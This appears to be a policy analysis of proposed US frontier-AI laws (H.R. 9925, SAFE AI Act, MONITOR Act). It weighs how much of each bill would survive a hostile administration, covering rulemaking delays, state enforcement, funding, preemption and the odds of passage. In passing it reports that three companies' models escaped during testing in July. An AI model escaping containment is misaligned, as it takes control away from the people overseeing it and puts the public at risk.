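| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Trahan (D) | Outside verification | Federal government | Keeps stronger laws | Released without Obernolte |

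### Duties that don't wait for a regulator

An administration can most easily disable a reporting law it dislikes by never writing the rules. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but it left important definitions to CISA and tied the start of the duty to the agency's final rule. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a key definition was still unsettled in June 2026. Most of that delay occurred without a president who was hostile to the law.

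The duties in H.R. 9925 depend on Commerce to different degrees. Developers could publish their frameworks and model reports without its help, because the bill itself lists what each document must contain. Incident reports depend on Commerce more, because they go through a channel that the Under Secretary must open within 180 days. Until it opens, a developer can say it has nowhere to send them. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must also tell the police within 24 hours, whatever Commerce has done. Verification is the weakest part, because the Under Secretary could postpone it indefinitely by licensing no verifiers.

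When an agency misses one of the 180-day deadlines, a court can enforce it but will usually just set a new one. Congress has a stronger tool, a default rule, known as a hammer, that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. In 1984 Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and barred companies from putting untreated waste in landfills if the agency failed to do so. This gave industry a reason to want the rules finished. An AI statute could require developers to email their reports to Commerce and two committees of Congress until a secure channel exists. Email is not very secure, and a default would be cruder than a proper rule, but companies would then press Commerce to build the channel.

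An administration couldn't nullify the MONITOR Act's licensing system through neglect, because a regulator that did nothing would keep new models off the market. The administration would have to approve every model instead, which would leave a record. But licensing could also be abused. Commerce took two Anthropic products off the market for 18 days in June, and a president with a grudge could do more damage with a licensing statute than with a reporting one.

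Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would apply almost at once, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill after 20 July 2027, those measures would begin after the inauguration on 20 January 2029, and the next president could delay them before any developer had complied. Biden's reporting rule was lost at a similar stage.

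### Enforcement by states and private parties

If federal officials won't enforce a law, someone else needs the power to do so. H.R. 9925 appears to give that power to state attorneys general, who can sue for penalties if they opt in to receive the confidential reports.

The drafting weakens much of this. States opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write regulations on opting in. A state could argue, perhaps successfully, that it doesn't need to wait for them, but a developer would have an easy first defence. States also can't sue over a violation while the federal Attorney General is suing the same company over it, and a later federal suit puts an earlier state suit on hold. The hold lifts only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could file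 a weak case and settle it cheaply.

Congress could fix both problems in a few lines by letting states enforce the law without opting in and letting their suits continue alongside federal ones. Developers would then face as many as 50 enforcers with different priorities, which is the patchwork Obernolte wants to avoid.

Federal campaign finance law offers another model. Someone who complains to the Federal Election Commission can ask a court to declare its inaction unlawful. If the commission still does not act within 30 days of such a ruling, the complainant can sue the alleged violator. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the commission's refusal to act because they had been denied information that they argued the law required to be public.

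Private suits would be easier to bring under laws that require publication. A researcher who wanted a safety framework that a developer had failed to publish would have a much better claim to have suffered an injury than one who complained that a developer had skipped a confidential report. However, competitors and activists could also use private suits to harass developers.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could work without any regulator. If one company's model hacked another company's systems, the second company could sue for damages no matter who was president, and its lawyers could demand the first company's internal documents. But such suits come after the harm, so they wouldn't give national security officials advance notice.

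### Money and officials

The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, in an annual spending bill. H.R. 9925 doesn't authorise any funding. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. Federal agencies normally have to hand fees to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money.

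Congress can give an agency money outside the yearly budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But Congress then loses its yearly check on the agency. The arrangement also fails if the agency's head refuses the money, as in February 2025, when the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next payment.

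*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and for setting no term and no limits on dismissal. The bill also gives the rulemaking power to the Under Secretary, so a Secretary could stall the rules by leaving the post empty.

A fixed term would add less protection than it seems to. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of an agency with significant executive power. The Court left room to protect some junior officers, but only those with limited duties and no power to make policy, which excludes an official who writes rules for an industry. A commission may not be much safer. In 2025 the Court let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of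 office while they challenged their dismissals, although the statutes allowed removal only for cause.

Drafters would do better to rely on officials outside the president's control. H.R. 9925 does this once, by having the head of GAO, who works for Congress, report every year on the market for verification organisations, so Congress would learn if Commerce had licensed none. Anthropic's draft avoids the risk of Commerce licensing no one by having evaluators register instead of obtaining a licence, but Commerce would then have less power to keep out bad evaluators.

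### State laws, sunsets and thresholds

Keeping state law in force is probably the most effective protection, because it doesn't depend on the federal government. H.R. 9925 instead restricts the states, with no end date and regardless of whether Commerce enforces the federal duties. An administration could therefore stop enforcing the federal law, and the states still couldn't step in.

The limits on state law would also apply immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and a court read "new" broadly, California would have to stop enforcing its own framework requirement that day, but the federal requirement would not begin until March 2028. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A better clause would suspend a state duty only while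 Commerce was enforcing an equivalent one, although developers would then have to follow any dispute over whether Commerce was doing so.

The June draft had a simpler safeguard, a time limit on its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the limit as three years, and Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains that the states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the preemption. A sunset clause usually weakens a law, as it does the Defense Production Act. But if only the preemption expires, inaction by Congress favours regulation, and the federal duties continue whether or not Congress renews it. Companies dislike the limit because they can't plan beyond the expiry date.

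Another flaw in H.R. 9925 is that the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the aim as reaching developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk. A court could hold the Under Secretary to that aim, and any increase would need notice and comment and at least 180 days before it took effect. Despite these obstacles, a hostile administration could still shrink the rule's coverage, and a supportive one couldn't lower the compute threshold to keep up with better methods.

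### How well each proposal would hold up

Under a hostile administration, H.R. 9925 would still give the public frameworks and model reports, since developers would be taking a risk by not publishing them. Most of its confidential reporting, verification and state enforcement could stall. If courts also decided that the bill had displaced SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the country might have less oversight than it has today. Trahan's revision removes that risk by keeping stronger state laws, which would make it much safer even if that were its only change.

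The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills and depends most on the executive. A president could recall the evaluators and weaken the standards, but the liability rule and state laws would remain. It would therefore still leave more protection in place than H.R. 9925, provided that it took effect in time. The MONITOR Act would be the hardest bill for an administration to neglect, but also the easiest for it to abuse.

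It is hard to judge whether the Senate's September draft would survive a change of administration. Its duty of care could apply without detailed rules because judges decide what precautions are reasonable, but the draft would also override state laws, which are the usual fallback. Anthropic's draft would leave a hostile administration little to dismantle because it gives the government few tasks. The White House framework would create no federal reporting duty that could survive, and it would remove state reporting duties.

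### The argument over legislating now

One reason to wait is that Congress would probably make mistakes that are hard to correct. Biden's threshold would have been one, since most leading models stayed below it. Supporters of legislation can answer that a statute may let the regulator adjust the details. H.R. 9925 shows how easily drafters get this wrong, but its error is in one clause and is easy to fix.

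Other opponents worry about innovation and small companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government concerned that overregulation will chill AI development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models. That is a fair answer on cost, because a company has to spend about $100 million on a training run before it owes even the basic reports, and at least $1 billion over three years before it has to hire an auditor. Licensing would be harder to defend on cost, because a new company may run out of money during a months-long wait for approval that a large company could afford.

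The strongest objection comes from people who want regulation. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, feared that passing Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger rules later. Congress rarely revisits a subject soon after passing a law on it, and companies could cite the existing law as proof that no more was needed.

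LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed the preemption but made it permanent, so it only partly met LawAI's conditions.

These arguments are strong objections to preemption but very weak ones to reporting. A badly designed form wastes some employees' time until somebody corrects it. Waiting also has a downside. When three companies' models escaped in testing in July, no federal law required the companies to tell anyone.

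### The chances of passage

None of these bills is likely to become law in 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Interest in Congress has grown since the July escapes. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will retake Congress in January. That should help the bills that keep state laws. When Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the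 Senate Commerce Committee, has already set out six principles for a law (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Winning the majority won't be enough for Democrats to pass a bill on their own. With 51 senators, they would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 16 Republican senators and 290 votes in a full House. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has put her name to any of the three newest proposals.

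It is hard to predict whether Trump would sign any of the three bills. His June order disclaims mandatory licensing and his March framework opposed a new regulator, which suggests he would veto the MONITOR Act and perhaps all three. But Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what his administration already does, and the Accord he signed in September says it may make sense to write its audits into law.

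A narrower bill has a better chance than any of these. It would probably require published frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, and Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill, as it did with the Corporate Transparency Act. The hardest bargaining would be over state law, because Republicans have wanted preemption in exchange for federal rules and many Democrats now refuse it. If such a bill passed in 2027, Trump's Commerce Department would write the first rules, unless the bill set a deadline of more than about 18 months, which would leave them to his successor.
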